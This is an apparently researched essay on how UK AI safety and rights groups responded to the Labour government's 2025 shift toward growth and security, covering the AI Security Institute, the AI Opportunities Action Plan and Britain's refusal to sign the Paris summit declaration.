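# How UK AI safety advocates responded to the government's 2025 turn toward growth and security

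## What Labour promised on AI safety in 2024, and the groups that had pressed for it

AI safety, the effort to understand and prevent harm from artificial intelligence, became part of British government policy in 2023. In early 2025 Keir Starmer's Labour government changed the approach within five weeks. On 13 January it published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for economic growth. On 11 February, at an international summit in Paris, it declined to sign the leaders' declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. Three days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Many British charities, think tanks, campaigners and researchers wanted ministers to control AI more tightly, and they had to decide whether to work with the new priorities or fight them. How much they had lost depends on what Labour had promised them in 2024.

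### An institute for testing advanced AI

The AI Safety Institute (AISI, under both of its names) grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, for which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced £100 million in April 2023. The money was at first meant to give Britain its own capability in large AI models and to spread their use, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation from the Centre for the Governance of AI. That June, Sunak moved the team towards safety and put Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, in charge. Hogarth had signed an open letter that spring asking AI companies to pause the training of their largest models for six months. In November 2023, as Sunak hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned the taskforce into AISI and left the economic work, such as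 finding uses for AI in public services, with policy officials.

Ministers set out the purpose of the new body in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. It would test the most advanced systems, do research on making them safer, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. The department expected early tests to cover four areas:

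- the help a model could give to someone planning a cyberattack or trying to obtain a weapon;
- "societal impacts", among them biased outputs, privacy harms and manipulation;
- the strength of the safeguards that are supposed to stop misuse;
- loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

AISI was not a regulator. It had no power to compel anyone, and companies gave it access to their models voluntarily. It would not certify any system as safe and took no responsibility for decisions to release one. It had no basis in an Act of Parliament, so ministers could change its name and remit on their own authority.

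The department's definitions of AI safety and AI security became important later. It defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, individual or global, and physical, psychological, social or economic. It defined AI security much more narrowly, as protecting AI systems from disruption, damage or theft by attackers. Algorithmic discrimination was therefore a safety problem but not a security problem. When the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, explained the renaming in a February 2025 statement to the UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he spoke of national security and protecting citizens from crime. That is much broader than protecting AI systems from attackers, but it still excludes most discrimination. The department admitted in 2023 that "frontier AI" was a contested term, and here it means the most capable general-purpose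 models at a given time.

Much of AISI's early staff and advice came from researchers who already worried about catastrophic risk. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the department employed one frontier AI researcher. Eleven weeks later the team, by then called the Frontier AI Taskforce, published its first progress report, which listed recruits from DeepMind, Microsoft and two American non-profits, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Yarin Gal of Oxford joined as research director, and David Krueger of Cambridge helped to plan the research. ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could copy themselves and adapt without human help, became a partner. Hogarth offered these people deep access to models and the computing power to study them, which they could otherwise find only inside AI companies.

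The advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI; Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on making AI systems do what their makers intend; the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency; and a deputy national security adviser. The security services were thus part of the project some 17 months before the government added "security" to its name in 2025.

Specialists in social harm also had a role, though a smaller one. The co-founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that designs ways for the public to steer technology, came on secondment to develop social tests. techUK (2024), the technology industry's trade association, noted that Rumman Chowdhury was later recruited for her expertise in social harms, and also noted a partnership with Apollo Research, a London organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. By the end of October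 2023, Hogarth (2023) counted 11 partner organisations in his second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*.

In May 2024, shortly before the general election, Hogarth reported in the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Fourth progress report* (2024) that it had more than 30 technical researchers. AISI had tested at least one frontier model before the model's release and had just published its first technical results. These covered cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems, but not societal impacts. This suggests that work on bias and democracy lagged behind the rest before Labour took office, though one batch of tests is weak evidence of an institution's priorities.

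### From manifesto to ministerial statement

Sunak did not want to add legal duties to this voluntary arrangement, and said in 2023 that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman in opposition, called him an "inaction man" and demanded binding requirements on the companies. In February 2024 Kyle promised a statutory code that would require AI companies to share their test data, according to *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, by the law firm Bird & Bird. The newsletter Transformer reported the day after the July election that he had also promised to put AISI on a statutory footing. An Act of Parliament would then set out its existence and powers, and a minister could not change them alone.

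The gap between the parties was narrower than Kyle's language implied. In February 2024 the Conservatives had accepted that every country would eventually want some mandatory rules for the most capable systems, but they thought it was too early to introduce them. Ritchie and colleagues conclude that Labour's position was not a radical departure, except that Labour was willing to replace voluntary commitments with concrete rules.

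Labour's manifesto reduced all this to one sentence, which pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. Labour did not present frontier regulation to voters as a way to slow growth. The pledge appears in the manifesto's chapter on the economy, *Kickstart economic growth*, two paragraphs after a promise to support the AI sector and clear planning barriers to datacentres. The same paragraph introduces a new office to help regulators approve products faster.

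In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out the new government's legislative plans, Charles III told Parliament that his government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation to place requirements on" developers of the most powerful models. The UK government's text, *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), gives the name of a bill in brackets after most such pledges, but not after this one. The Institute for Government, a think tank, counted 40 bills in the programme, the most since 2005, so lack of room hardly explains the omission.

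Euronews (2024) wrote that a bill was widely predicted, but Transformer had relayed reports that one was unlikely in the first session, even though officials had begun drafting. Bird & Bird's lawyers found nothing in the speech or its background notes about what the requirements would contain. Ritchie and colleagues suggest, without documenting it, that one possible reason was ministers' fear of losing investment, above all from America. This fits with Kyle's remark, once in office, that he had to apply "a sense of statecraft" to companies that outspent the British state on innovation.

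On 26 July, nine days after the speech, Kyle gave the fullest account of the policy in a written statement to the UK Parliament, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024). He began with growth, saying he had asked Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, to write a plan by September for growing the AI sector and spreading AI through the economy. His department would set up an AI Opportunities Unit to carry it out. He then turned to risk, saying the government would legislate to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. The same law would put AISI on a statutory footing with "a permanent remit", and a consultation on the proposals would open "shortly".

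The document that contained Labour's most detailed safety promises also commissioned the Action Plan. Kyle justified the promises in the plan's terms, saying legislation would end regulatory uncertainty for developers, strengthen public trust and raise business confidence. He also kept the proposed law narrow. It would place no new rules on people and firms that use AI, and would deal with "the AI systems of tomorrow and not today". The headline points of the UK government's press release that day were all about opportunity.

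Choosing Clifford to write the growth plan may have softened the effect on safety advocates, because he had helped to build the safety institute. He had been Sunak's joint representative for the Bletchley summit and vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board.

The consultation did not come soon. In January 2025 Heywood, of the law firm Taylor Wessing, expected it no earlier than the spring. In August 2026 Ritchie, who co-wrote the history above, was still asking for the manifesto pledge to be honoured, this time by a new prime minister. *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* argued that the case for regulation had rested on hypothetical capabilities in 2024 and no longer did. Ministers had never set a date, so advocates had to campaign against a delay rather than a clearly broken promise.

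### Who wanted what

Kyle's distinction between the systems of tomorrow and those of today happened to match a division among the people who had pressed for AI law. The extreme-risk groups worry mainly about catastrophe from advanced AI, while the rights and accountability groups worry mainly about harm that AI already does through discrimination, surveillance and misinformation. Kyle's proposed law addressed the concerns of the extreme-risk groups. Apart from the deepfake ban, Labour had offered the rights and accountability groups very little.

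Among the extreme-risk groups, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience was the closest to government. This London think tank, which depends on philanthropic grants, wrote for officials in the style they used themselves. Early in 2024, as Ritchie and colleagues record, its staff warned the Conservatives that if they delayed, harms would go unaddressed, other countries would set the terms of regulation, and innovation might suffer because businesses did not know what rules to expect. The Centre stayed close to government. Richard Moulange of the Centre and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research both contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the scientific evidence on AI risk for which AISI provides the secretariat.

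ControlAI pressed ministers from outside government. Andrea Miotti founded it to prevent human extinction from superintelligence, hypothetical AI that would exceed human ability at almost all tasks and might escape human control. By 2026 ControlAI was asking for a law to prohibit the development of such systems. It had drafted a bill, briefed parliamentarians and given the public a tool for writing to their MPs. It is a British non-profit company. Its American arm declared gifts and donations as its main income for 2025 in the Bundestag lobby register, Germany's public list of lobbyists, but that entry does not cover the British company's accounts. PauseAI UK, the British branch of an international protest movement, wanted governments to halt the training of ever more powerful models. It relied on volunteers and demonstrations and had the least access to ministers of the three groups.

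A small circle of donors funded research on extreme risk. GovAI, the centre where Ritchie and colleagues worked, discloses that most of its funding has come from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, with some from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and similar bodies. GovAI also had close ties to the state, organising a conference with AISI in California in November 2024 on AI companies' safety policies.

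The rights and accountability groups had broader concerns and more varied income. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which the Nuffield Foundation set up and funds, researches how AI affects people and society. It wanted laws covering everyday uses of AI in places such as hospitals, schools and welfare offices. The institute had some standing in Whitehall. In the 2023 founding paper, the department named it among the organisations whose work AISI would build on when testing for societal impacts.

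Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, wanted stronger duties on companies to deal with false information. Its income has included grants, donations and payments from technology companies such as Google and Meta. It keeps its distance from politicians because it checks their claims, including Labour's on the economy. In *The Labour government's plans for growth*, it declined to predict how the new government's policies would affect GDP. Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation funded by members' subscriptions and grants, campaigned against surveillance and in defence of data protection law. It was usually critical of ministers, whatever their party.

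If Transformer's account is right, none of these groups was the main outside influence on Labour's AI policy as the party entered government. Transformer relayed a report that Kirsty Innes of Labour Together, a think tank close to Starmer's leadership, was in effect writing that policy, and noted that Faculty, a British AI company, had lent a member of staff to Kyle's office.

### Adapting and opposing

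From here on, an organisation "adapts" when it accepts the government's aims of growth or national security and argues that safety measures serve them. A think tank would be adapting if it told the Treasury that compulsory testing of frontier models would reassure investors and so bring more datacentres to Britain, even though it was asking for a law that ministers have put off. An organisation "opposes" when it rejects those aims, or the narrowing of safety that came with them, and campaigns for a reversal. A charity would be opposing if it petitioned Parliament to restore AISI's work on bias and argued that growth is no reason to neglect people whom an algorithm has wrongly refused benefits.

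The words describe what an organisation does on a given occasion, and the same organisation can do both. The invented charity might spend the next week telling a security minister that biased facial recognition lets dangerous people through airports. Which word applies depends on the organisation's argument rather than its demand, since two groups can want the same bill for opposite reasons.

Adapting in 2025 and 2026 did not always show a change of mind. A year before the Action Plan, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience was already telling a Conservative government that businesses needed regulatory certainty. In July 2024, Kyle gave the same reason for legislating. An advocate who repeated it in 2025 may simply have been holding ministers to their own argument.

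## January 2025: the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the first responses

On 13 January 2025 Peter Kyle laid Matt Clifford's Action Plan before the UK Parliament, along with the government's response, in which ministers said what they would do about each of the plan's 50 recommendations. Clifford wanted the state to build up computing power, data and skills, spread AI through public services and business, and help create British companies at the leading edge of the technology. Regulation and safety came at the end of his first chapter, after data centres, datasets, scholarships and visas.

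Clifford based his recommendations on four principles. The first was "Be on the side of innovators", and he wanted every part of the programme judged by whether it helps people and organisations "trying to do new and ambitious things in the UK". The others were that the government should become a better customer for AI, attract capital and talent, and build on existing British strengths. None of the four concerned protecting people from harm. Starmer echoed the first in the press release announcing the plan, saying the AI industry "needs a government that is on their side" (Fortune, 2025).

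Clifford also argued for moving quickly, because he thought the risks of underinvesting and underpreparing were "much greater than the risks from the opposite", which he called an "asymmetric bet". He wrote that experts on balance expected AI to keep improving quickly. If they were wrong, Britain would still benefit from existing AI systems and from the infrastructure and skills it had paid for. If they were right, only countries with a stake in advanced AI could help shape it.

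Clifford weighed the risk of underinvesting in AI against its "opposite", which seems to mean spending money on a technology that then disappoints. He did not weigh misuse or loss of control. Someone worried about catastrophe could accept his forecast of rapid progress and draw a different conclusion, since mistakes with more capable systems may do more harm. His closest answer to this concern was that the countries that decide how advanced systems work, "including their approach to safety", would have great power over everyone's lives, so Britain needed its own companies at the frontier. He proposed a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, that would invest in such companies and offer them data, sites for computing and help with visas in return for some influence over how frontier AI was governed. Clifford thus argued that growth would give Britain a say over safety, whereas an advocate who was adapting,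 in the sense set out earlier, would argue that safety helps growth.

The prime minister made a similar argument in a speech that morning (Starmer, 2025, *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan*). He praised the Conservatives for founding AISI and promised to build on it, but disagreed with their approach: "We shouldn't just focus on safety and leave the rest to the market". He said of new technology in public services that fear of a small risk too often made people miss a massive opportunity, and that being left behind was the bigger danger. He was also bringing Clifford into Downing Street to help carry out the plan.

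### Eight recommendations on regulation and safety

Clifford began his section on regulation by calling Britain's existing "pro-innovation" approach a strength to preserve. He accepted that the government had to protect citizens, particularly marginalised groups, from the most significant risks, but "without blocking the path towards AI's transformative potential". Although bad rules could keep useful products out of medicine, he wrote, good regulation gave firms the confidence to invest. His example was financial technology, where start-ups had benefited from regulatory sandboxes, which let firms try out products under a regulator's supervision.

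Eight recommendations followed, numbered 23 to 30. Ministers postponed most of the funding decisions to the Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years.

| Recommendation | What Clifford asked for | What ministers answered |
|---|---|---|
| 23. AISI | Continued support and growth for AISI, and quick clarity on frontier rules | Agreed. Funding to follow in Spending Reviews; a consultation on a law, and an intention to make AISI a statutory body; "Spring 2025" |
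| 24. Text and data mining (copying works to train AI) | Copyright rules at least as competitive as the EU's | A consultation was already open |
| 25. Money for regulators | A commitment to fund their AI expertise, some of it urgently | Agreed. Departments to assess needs before the 2025 Spending Review; no sum |
| 26. Guidance to regulators | A focus on "safe AI innovation" in every department's guidance | Agreed, where a department saw a problem and the law allowed such guidance |
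| 27. Priority sectors | Faster adoption in promising fields, with sandboxes | Agreed. The Regulatory Innovation Office to identify the sectors |
| 28. Annual reports | A requirement on all regulators to show how they had enabled AI-driven innovation and growth | Agreed, but as a "request" to regulators with significant AI activity |
| 29. Assurance (checking that AI works as claimed) | Investment in new tools, partly through larger AISI research grants | Agreed. The department would "seek to prioritise" more money for the grants |
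| 30. Alan Turing Institute | A fuller role for the national AI research institute | Agreed. An update in autumn 2025 |

The recommendations about regulators mattered most to the rights and accountability groups, because existing regulators were the main protection against the harms those groups worried about. Regulators already had a Growth Duty, a legal obligation to take account of economic growth. Clifford wanted them to publish figures showing that they were fulfilling it, such as how long they took to issue guidance or decide on licences, but he did not ask them to also report the harms they had prevented.

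If regulators still lacked the incentive to promote innovation, Clifford suggested, the government could consider a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" and statutory powers. This body would issue pilot AI products with licences that overrode the rules of a particular sector, and it would accept liability for the risks. He suggested trying it first on a small scale and for specific uses.

The government's response was milder than the plan on these points. Ministers would ask only some regulators for the annual reports, and would not require them. They did not mention the central body. Bird & Bird nevertheless saw the regulators' job moving from regulating AI to promoting it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, did not publicly object to the new emphasis. In its *Statement in response to AI Action Plan* (2025), Stephen Almond said that the office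 would help organisations to "innovate and grow responsibly while upholding people's rights and freedoms", and pointed out that it already ran a sandbox.

### The frontier AI law in a table row

Clifford's position on the promised law for frontier AI was unclear. Lawyers at Clifford Chance (2025) described the plan as agnostic about whether Britain should regulate frontier models at all, which is a fair reading, since he never argued for binding requirements on developers. He did say that it was "essential to act quickly" to make clear how the government would regulate frontier models, and that any such regulation should above all preserve the "capability, trust and collaboration" that AISI had built up. He presumably meant AISI's relations with the companies, which gave it access to their models voluntarily and might have been less open with a regulator.

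Ministers went further than Clifford here, but their response mentions a frontier AI law only once, in the table row that answers recommendation 23. They wrote that the department would consult on legislation "to provide regulatory certainty to help kickstart growth" and to protect "UK citizens and assets" from the critical risks of the next generation of the most powerful models. The government "intends" to establish AISI as a statutory body. The pages of prose before the table contain two sentences on regulation, one of them partly about copyright.

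This had the same substance and reasoning as Kyle's July 2024 commitment, but now had a date. Ministers did change how openly they talked about it. Kyle's new statement, the UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025), lists growth zones, computing power, an energy council and a team to support national champions, but does not mention a law. "We have led the world on AI safety," Kyle wrote, before turning to the duty to lead in seizing opportunities.

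Starmer's speech made the commitment harder to interpret. "We will test and understand AI before we regulate it", he said, so that regulation would be proportionate and based on science. He could have meant this about AI in general and still wanted a narrow law for a handful of developers within the year, or he could have been preparing the ground for no law at all. Lawyers who advise AI businesses were divided about how much of the commitment remained. Hogan Lovells' *Unpacking the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan* records a shift in tone from "safety and risk" to "opportunity and growth", but the firm still expected a narrow bill on frontier AI. A couple of weeks after the announcement, Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (2025) complained that the government had not further clarified the regulatory regime.

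The government held no consultation on its AI bill in spring 2025. It was still preparing one at the end of August, when the Ada Lovelace Institute published tests for the bill, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025).

### Objections to missing safeguards

Most of the organisations that responded in January welcomed the aim of growth and asked for protections alongside it. The Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, published the Ada Lovelace Institute's full statement in *expert reaction to the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan*, a collection of comments for journalists. Gaia Marcus, the institute's director, began by agreeing that Britain should shape AI rather than leave the decisions to others. She welcomed the commitment on resources for regulators and Clifford's aim of using the state's buying power to influence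 the technology.

Her warnings mostly concerned what might cause the plan to fail. She said there would be "no bigger roadblock" to AI's potential than a loss of public confidence, and she applied this to several parts of the plan. Patients might turn against sharing health data, as they had before. Departments that ran pilots quickly needed incentives to run them safely, and a way to tell one another what had not worked. Regulators with formal growth goals might be discredited if the public stopped seeing them as its protectors. In most of this, Marcus was adapting her case to the government's aims. Her point about regulators was a partial exception. She made a claim about their purpose, that their primary role "should be to protect the public", but supported it with a practical argument about trust.

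Marcus also asked ministers to look "beyond a narrow subset of extreme risks" and to produce a credible plan for dealing with AI's broader harms. This was a criticism of the frontier law's narrow scope as much as of the Action Plan.

The Open Data Institute (ODI), a non-profit that works on how organisations share and use data, had contributed ideas to Clifford's review the previous summer and saw some of them in the resulting plan. It wanted rules for the National Data Library, the government's planned store of public datasets for researchers and companies. It noted that Clifford had not said how the people affected by AI in public services would influence the library's design, and that he had proposed guidelines for releasing data but no formal standards for its quality or origins. He had also left the funding vague and had not mentioned the data bill then going through Parliament.

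The Scottish AI Alliance's *Our Response to the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan* gave the personal opinions of members of its governance group, not a collective position. Most were enthusiastic. Angus Allan, a product manager at the technology company CreateFuture, praised the plan's ambition but found it "light on concrete measures for ethical AI development". He was one of the few respondents that month to mention future systems that might pose "profound risks to society", and he thought Britain could show other countries how to manage those risks while competing hard. Yunhyong Kim, a lecturer at the University of Glasgow, suggested a people's parliament or mock committees to involve the public in each stage of the plan, from infrastructure to regulation. Ministers kept promising "safe AI innovation", but Linzi Penman, a lawyer at DLA Piper, complained that companies did not know which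 benchmark they had to meet or how different regulators would interpret "safe".

Other contributors to the Science Media Centre's collection were more specific about technical limits. Anthony Cohn, a computer scientist at Leeds, pointed out that generative AI invents things and that nobody can reliably predict when it will fail. He wanted people closely involved wherever AI was used for safety or other critical purposes. Shweta Singh of Warwick raised concerns about surveillance, noting that facial recognition had misidentified people of colour and led to wrongful arrests. Adam Leon Smith, a fellow of BCS, the professional body for computing, thought Clifford had understood the commercial value of safety and proportionate regulation, but still wanted strong technical standards and "guardrails" for frontier AI to prevent rushed releases.

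### Objections to the goal

Almost nobody objected to growth itself. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW, 2025), a research charity that studies how technology changes jobs, came closest. It wrote that "growth and productivity are not ends in themselves" but "means to a better society", by which it meant a fairer one with more good work. IFOW ranked the government's aims differently but did not reject them, and it was otherwise friendly, saying it was "encouraged" by the plan. It was about to launch the final report of its three-year review of work and wellbeing, with the science minister, Patrick Vallance, as keynote speaker.

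Others questioned whether the growth would come and who would benefit. Clifford had written that AI adoption could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030, a figure he took from Public First's report *Google's Impact in the UK 2023*. None of the contributors to the Science Media Centre's collection disputed the size of the potential gains, and Singh gave her own estimate of £47 billion a year. But she asked whether the gains would again be concentrated in London and the South East, and whether reliance on foreign-owned companies such as DeepMind would leave Britain with less of the intellectual property. Cohn warned against treating AI as a "magic panacea", and said a scholarship scheme for 100 students was tiny compared with the tens of thousands of specialists Clifford wanted.

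Television producers had a more immediate grievance about recommendation 24. Oyama (2025), in *Pact Response to AI Opportunities Plan*, urged members of the producers' trade body to write to their MPs and ask that every option in the copyright consultation stay open.

No statement about the plan from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, ControlAI or PauseAI UK has been found, though they may have made one. If they did stay quiet, part of the reason may be that, in the documents, Clifford praised the institute that groups focused on extreme risks most wanted to keep, and ministers repeated their promise of the law those groups most wanted passed.

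### The case that Britain had worried too much

Some organisations thought the plan corrected an earlier mistake. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, issued a statement from its head of digital policy for the UK and EU, Ayesha Bhatti. Bhatti, in *UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan Offers a Promising Pathway*, listed two British "missteps" on AI: "an excessive focus on AI safety" and cuts to funding. She called the recommendations "a welcome and much-needed shift" and credited ministers with embracing all 50. (They had in fact agreed only partially to two, on a media archive for training AI and on visas for graduates, and had answered the one on copyright by pointing to a consultation.)

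In her one-paragraph statement, she did not explain what the safety work had cost the economy. The two missteps are also largely unrelated. Labour had cancelled a large supercomputer in Edinburgh soon after taking office, and it had justified the decision by the state of the public finances, without mentioning AI risk. A better argument for Bhatti's view is that ministers have limited attention and Sunak had devoted much of his to a summit and a testing institute. Blair and Hague, the former Labour prime minister and the former Conservative leader, supported the plan on grounds of competition. They did not mention safety in their warning that, without urgent action, Britain would "fall far behind" countries such as China and South Korea.

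### Whether the plan demoted safety

Natasha Buckley and Pia Hüsch wrote a commentary, *Shifting the UK's AI Focus*, for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank. They concluded that safety and security had been priorities for Sunak but no longer featured prominently. They also noted that Labour had not abolished any safety body and had confirmed AISI's importance. They were struck by how little Clifford had written about national security beyond promising close collaboration with the people responsible for it.

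The evidence supports both halves of their finding. Clifford listed AISI among the foundations without which his ambitions "would not be credible". He wanted it to expand, held it up as a model for recruiting elite researchers, and credited it with being the first such institute to test frontier models before release. He probably did not want to sideline it. But none of the four principles was about safety, Starmer was impatient with an approach that "just" focused on it, and the recommendations required regulators to account for growth and nothing else.

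RUSI compared Labour with Sunak, but the demotion looks smaller against Labour's own manifesto, which had already tied the frontier law to growth. Ministers had moved a promise from a headline to a table row without withdrawing it. AISI's budget would depend on the Spending Review, and its statutory footing on a consultation that had not opened.

The loss was also uneven. In January 2025 the extreme-risk groups still had an institute, an intention to legislate and a date, while the rights and accountability groups had none of these. They relied on the ordinary regulators, which the government was now asking to publish what they had done for innovation. Clifford did include "societal resilience" in the AISI research he wanted to expand, and this was the closest his AI safety recommendations came to the wider harms Marcus had in mind.

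## 11 February 2025: the UK declines to sign the Paris declaration

Four weeks after the Action Plan, Peter Kyle represented Britain at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in a series of international meetings that Rishi Sunak had begun at Bletchley Park. Keir Starmer did not attend. The hosts, France and India, had prepared a declaration for leaders to endorse when the summit closed on 11 February. China signed it, but Britain and the United States did not.

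Some British advocates had attacked the declaration before ministers refused to sign it, so advocates could not simply treat the refusal as a loss for safety.

### What the signatories agreed to

Fifty-seven countries signed the declaration, along with the Vatican, the EU and the African Union Commission, according to *Refusal to sign AI declaration was ‘based on what’s best’* (2025), a Press Association report published by LBC. Other reports put the total as high as 61. Laura Caroli compared this with 29 signatories at Bletchley and 11 at the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, in *France's AI Action Summit*, an explainer for the American foreign policy think tank CSIS.

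The signatories set six priorities: widening access to AI to narrow the digital divide between rich and developing countries; keeping the technology "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"; encouraging innovation without a few firms dominating the market; promoting uses of AI that improve working life; making AI sustainable "for people and the planet"; and strengthening international cooperation on governance.

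The signatories attached only a few concrete actions to the declaration's aims. They launched a platform and incubator for public interest AI, meant to help countries share data, computing power and tools for auditing AI systems. They welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency, and planned a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. They also repeated earlier promises to start a global dialogue and a scientific panel on AI through the United Nations. The declaration was a political statement and created no legal duties.

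Apart from the word "safe" in its list of adjectives, the declaration covered safety only in one short paragraph near the end. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments that companies and governments had made there, and promised more work on transparency and on AI's risks to "information integrity". A week before the summit, Transformer's *Leaked* had published a draft dated 30 January that differed little from the final version.

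Governments had gone much further at the earlier meetings. At Bletchley they had recognised substantial risks from deliberate misuse and from losing control of AI systems. At Seoul they had agreed to identify the point at which a frontier model's risks would become severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready for Paris. Transformer found no such thresholds in the draft Paris declaration, nor any plan to develop them. The omission was probably deliberate, since the summit's chief organiser, Anne Bouverot, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

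The final version also began with a note, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), that limited it to civil uses of AI. The drafters said this limit followed the practice of previous summits.

### The reasons ministers gave

On 10 February, the day before the refusal, Politico reported that Britain would not sign, according to UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration ‘not strong enough’ says Lovelace Institute* (2025). The next day, while talks continued, Starmer's spokesman would say only that Britain signed up to initiatives "in the UK's national interests", according to The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit*.

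Downing Street gave a fuller explanation that afternoon, reported in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). Officials thought the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal well enough with "harder questions" about national security. A spokesman added that the declaration did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security". The government stressed that it agreed with much of the declaration and had signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

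These reasons were plausible but vague. A complaint about unclear governance had some basis, because the declaration referred to work by the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and several other bodies without settling which should do what. It also left out the misuse and loss-of-control risks that governments had discussed at Bletchley. It is less clear what ministers meant by "opportunity". They had just published a growth plan and might have thought the declaration too cautious, but they did not say so, and they did not use the word "opportunity" in their later explanations to Parliament.

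The AI minister, Feryal Clark, was no more precise on the day, saying there were areas "we didn't quite agree with" (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025, *UK just ‘didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*).

Peers spent the next five months trying to find out which areas she meant. One asked whether the government meant to suggest amendments. In his answer on 26 February, the science minister, Patrick Vallance, repeated the two main reasons and did not mention amendments, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. On 29 April the Liberal Democrat peer Susan Kramer asked him which words ministers had wanted to remove, and he offered to write to her with "the precise details" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). It is unclear whether he did. Another Liberal Democrat, Tim Clement-Jones, asked whether Britain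 was going backwards after hosting Bletchley and signing up at Seoul. Vallance denied it and pointed to AISI's work.

In July the Earl of Effingham, a Conservative, asked a heritage minister, Fiona Twycross, why Britain had refused to sign. In her letter of 24 July, Twycross (2025) repeated the February explanation almost word for word. She linked it to the AI law the government still intended to introduce, saying any legislation had to fit "a broader global approach to AI security", and promised to keep the burden on businesses low. She did not identify any passage that Britain had objected to.

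### Whether Britain was following the United States

Many observers suspected that the government had refused to sign in order to stay close to Donald Trump's new administration. Downing Street denied it, saying "This isn't about the US", and a minister, Alex Norris, denied it again on television the next morning. The government would have found it hard to admit such a motive, so the denials are weak evidence against it.

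Caroli concluded that Britain and the United States had refused to sign "for very different reasons". Giulia Torchio of the European Policy Centre reported in *The Paris Summit* (2025) that American delegates had objected to references to existential risk, environmental impact and a role for the UN. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". A columnist in the *Taipei Times* (2025) thought Britain's reason seemed to be the opposite of America's, and more sensible.

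If the reports of American objections are right, Britain wanted the declaration to say more about a subject that the United States wanted to play down. Britain signed the sustainability agreement, which suggests that it did not share the American dislike of environmental language. The emphasis on security also fitted the government's other plans, since it renamed AISI the AI Security Institute three days later.

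The evidence that the US influenced the British decision is mostly circumstantial. The Press Association had linked Britain's expected refusal to American concerns about the wording before either government explained its decision. Transformer had predicted the American refusal a week earlier, so British officials had time to take it into account. Britain was also trying to avoid a trade dispute. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* noted that Trump had decided to impose tariffs on steel and aluminium, and that Britain was not expected to retaliate immediately.

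Herbie Bradley, an adviser and former AISI employee, had told Transformer that the draft contained "effectively nothing except for platitudes" and nothing concrete about technical research or government testing. He thought signing would not be in the new American administration's interests, and that if it declined, Britain should "strongly consider" declining too. His advice shows that the two explanations could easily both be true, because someone who thought the declaration empty had little reason to annoy Washington by signing it.

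The security objection was probably genuine, but it does not fully explain the decision. Governments often sign weak statements and ask for stronger ones later. Britain agreed with much of this one, would have taken on no legal duties by signing, and risked offending Emmanuel Macron, the French president, by refusing. Its relations with Washington were a possible reason to take that risk. No internal government document has yet shown how much weight ministers gave to each reason.

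### The critics of the refusal

Full Fact responded the same day with *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), in which Andrew Dudfield, its head of AI, warned that the government was endangering Britain's "hard-won credibility" as a leader in safe and trustworthy AI. On the charity's main concern, he argued that ministers were leaving technology companies to decide how to define, label and handle misleading AI-generated information. Full Fact had a direct interest in the declaration, because information integrity was one of the few risks the signatories had promised to keep working on. Dudfield used the refusal to ask for stronger rules at home and appealed to a reputation that ministers also valued, but he did not argue that the declaration would have protected anyone.

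Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint what exactly in that statement the government disagrees with". His criticism was narrower than Dudfield's, as he questioned the government's explanation without saying that Britain should have signed. Ministers' answers in Parliament supported his criticism.

Jeni Tennison, who runs Connected by Data, a non-profit that wants communities to have more say over data, told Computer Weekly that Britain might simply be trying to "stay on the good side of Trump and US investors". Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute attacked the wider claim that regulation stifles innovation, asking how anyone's life improved when an opaque AI system fired them without explanation. Adam Leon Smith of BCS cited a survey in which 88% of technology experts wanted Britain to lead on global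 ethical standards, but accepted that it could do so without a declaration.

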